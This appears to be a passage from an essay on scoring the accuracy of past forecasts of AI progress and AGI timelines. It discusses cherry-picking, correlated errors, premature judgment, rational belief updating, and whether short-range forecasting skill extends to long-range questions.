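Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with supporters listing forecasts that now look prescient and skeptics listing famous failures. The history of AI has examples of both. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots and export controls, while Hans Moravec expected strong AI around 2010 and the young Eliezer Yudkowsky aimed for 2005.

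A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, summarises one of the more thorough reviews of futurists' past predictions. Luu, who carried out the review, concluded that their record was quite bad, contrary to Holden Karnofsky's more favourable view. This is a good reason to distrust famous futurists but a weaker reason to distrust a survey of researchers, because people rarely become famous as futurists by making cautious predictions with probabilities.

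The best protection against cherry-picking is to score every item on a list that somebody else wrote before the results were known. Benjamin Todd's scorecard doesn't meet that standard, because he chose the items himself. Levermore (2023) came closer by checking all 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. He judged that AI had done 10 of them by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The score would have been worse if all their dates had been 50% further away or a third closer.

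The researchers therefore seem to have had the overall pace about right, but they were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would complete. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks were expected to be completed, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' weaker result on individual tasks is partly due to Levermore's method, since he rounded most probabilities down to 10% or 50%. He also had to judge doubtful cases himself, and estimated that the true number of completed tasks was between 7 and 15.

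### Forecasters who share their errors

If 2,778 researchers expect HLMI around 2047 and it arrives in 2030, that counts as one surprise rather than 2,778, because their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand forecasts is no more accurate than averaging two with independent errors.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned that groups of visitors with "presumably correlated views" had answered their poll, and Müller and Bostrom mention a significant overlap between that poll's respondents and those at the AGI-09 conference. The similar medians of these early polls, 2040 and 2050, are therefore not independent evidence for a mid-century date.

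Agreement between newer forecasts raises the same problem. Sarma and colleagues call surveys, markets and computing-based models independent methods, and say their common shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. But they also warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. The warning seems more important, because so many forecasters relied on METR's November report on Anthropic.

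Combining forecasts still helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it didn't beat extending the trend. A scorer can allow for shared errors by treating each group as a single forecaster and judging it on many questions about different subjects. The subjects should differ because four AI benchmarks whose scores all rose quickly are closer to one test than to four.

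### Judging too early

We can tell that a forecast was too late as soon as the event happens, but we can't tell that it was too early until the predicted date has passed. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI was 27 years away from solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and within three years it was clear that they were wrong. They also thought AI was 17 years away from wiring a house. If that date is too early, nobody will know until after 2040. A list of misses drawn up in 2026 will therefore contain mostly cases where AI succeeded earlier than predicted, even if the researchers made both kinds of mistake equally often.

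Todd's scorecard has the same bias on a scale of months. Levermore avoided some of it by leaving out the half of the survey that asked for probabilities within 10, 20 and 50 years, because none of those periods had ended. The ten-year period ended in 2026, and scoring those answers would be a fair new test of the 2016 respondents.

For AGI itself, the scorer should set a date in advance and count the absence of AGI by that date as a result. The last two columns in the table are for this. Without them, someone who forecast AGI for 2020, 2023 and 2026 would get full credit for an eventual correct forecast and no penalty for the wrong ones.

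### What revisions reveal

We can test forecasters' revisions without waiting for AGI. A coherent forecaster's probability for a fixed event should equal the probability she expects, on average, to give it later. If she expects to give it 40% next year, she already has a reason to give it 40% today.

In an essay on how people change their minds about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise the average of the possible later values would exceed the present one, when the two should be equal.

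The principle applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, not to the median date. A forecaster might have adopted the Oxford poll's dates in 2011 and learnt nothing since except that human-level AI has not arrived. At the start of 2027 she has to remove the 9% probability she had put on earlier years and scale up the rest. Her median moves from 2050 to about 2062, though nothing has surprised her. The same adjustment moves Müller and Bostrom's median from 2040 to about 2049. A median that moves a few years later may therefore reflect only the passage of time, while one that ends up where it started, as Metaculus's did, is a sign of growing optimism about the pace of progress.

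Her probability of arrival by 2040 also falls, from about 32% to 25%. She could have predicted that it would probably fall, but this doesn't break the rule, because there was also a 9% chance that AI would arrive and send the figure to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still about 32%. Many small steps in one direction can be coherent if they balance a small chance of a large step in the other. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* makes this point against people who see a steady trend in someone's beliefs and tell them to jump to the end of it.

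This defence works for forecasts that drift later, but the ones that need explaining moved earlier, even though years without AGI should have moved them later.

The AI Impacts surveys show a less steady drift than their medians suggest. With even interpolation, respondents gave HLMI by 2040 a chance of about 27% in the 2016 survey, 24% in 2022 and 36% in 2023. If the 2016 respondents had learnt only that HLMI hadn't arrived by 2022, their 27% would have fallen to about 21%. So researchers seem to have found progress slightly faster than expected over those six years, and much faster over the next fourteen months. Two upward surprises, from partly different people, are too few to establish a pattern.

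### Did forecasters react too slowly?

Over five years, the average wait for AGI forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five, according to Forethought. The passage of time accounts for only five years of that drop of about 45. The rest might suggest that forecasters kept moving too little and had to move again.

Hindsight makes this conclusion look more certain than it is. If AGI arrives by 2030, every coherent forecaster's probability for that date will have risen to 100%, usually in several steps. These forecasters will look slow even if each step was the right size for the evidence they had. Carlsmith therefore expects people to move towards the truth as evidence arrives, whatever the truth is. New models also appear at intervals, so a sensible forecaster might move their date slightly later in quiet months and sharply earlier after a release.

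*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a test that doesn't depend on the direction of the moves. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50%. For a coherent forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. More movement than that suggests that she is reacting to noise, and less suggests that she is ignoring evidence.

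Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, a movement of 0.04, while her uncertainty rose by 0.10. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, a movement of 0.01, while his uncertainty fell by 0.06. Cotra moved more than the rule predicts and Greenblatt moved less, but neither result means much, because movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. The test needs dozens of forecasters who record probabilities for the same fixed dates over several years. Most published AI timelines are medians, so they can't be tested this way.

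The better evidence that forecasters react slowly comes from benchmarks, where many forecasting questions now have known answers. Forecasters kept underestimating progress on them, in Todd's case partly because he only half trusted the faster trend. People in laboratory experiments also usually revise their beliefs by less than the evidence justifies, though these experiments have mostly used strong evidence, and we know less about how people treat weak evidence.

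Slow reactions alone can't explain the changes in AGI dates. Many forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which looks more like overreaction. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes how people can overreact. Someone who hears one acquaintance after another announce a new belief may update a little each time, without realising that they are all relying on the same piece of evidence. That person should then move partway back. In that case, a forecaster who extended the recent trend in AGI dates would move further in the wrong direction.

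### From short range to long range

Nobody can yet score AGI forecasts, so it would help to know whether people who are accurate on short-term questions are also accurate on long-term ones. There is little evidence that they are. Muehlhauser found that the best-known tournaments mostly asked about events one to six months away, and that nobody involved in the most prominent long-range studies seemed to have checked the results.

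Tetlock and colleagues later provided some of the missing evidence by checking, in 2022, forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups had estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also estimated the probability that particular borders would change over the same periods.

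| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than the other forecasters, and better than a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance how often countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Skill at long-range forecasting is therefore possible, and it lasted longer in the subject where expertise had helped at short range.

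In the 2022 tournament, AI experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI benchmark questions. They gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. That might be a reason to give more weight to the experts' AGI dates, but anyone who expected faster progress on everything would have won on those four questions, whether or not they understood AI. Across all 38 questions scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

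Nuclear proliferation is also easier to forecast than AGI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and have happened before, and even so only three countries on their list went nuclear. AGI has no previous cases to supply a base rate.

A person can also forecast well over short periods and still make mistakes when extending those forecasts to longer ones. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, it has about a 53% chance of happening within 25 years (1 − 0.97^25 ≈ 0.53). Many people underestimate how quickly such chances add up, so their long-range estimate may be too low even when their yearly estimate is right.

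Scoring many questions together can show whether forecasters consistently err in one direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* checks where each result fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, results should land in the lowest tenth of the distribution about as often as in any other tenth. Metaculus passed this test when all the questions were pooled, but only because its users' errors on benchmarks and on computing power were in opposite directions and cancelled out. An AGI date depends on both kinds of quantity, so passing the pooled test doesn't show that the errors would also cancel in an AGI forecast.

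The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. The results will show for the first time whether the forecasters who were accurate about AI over two or three years were also accurate over eight.
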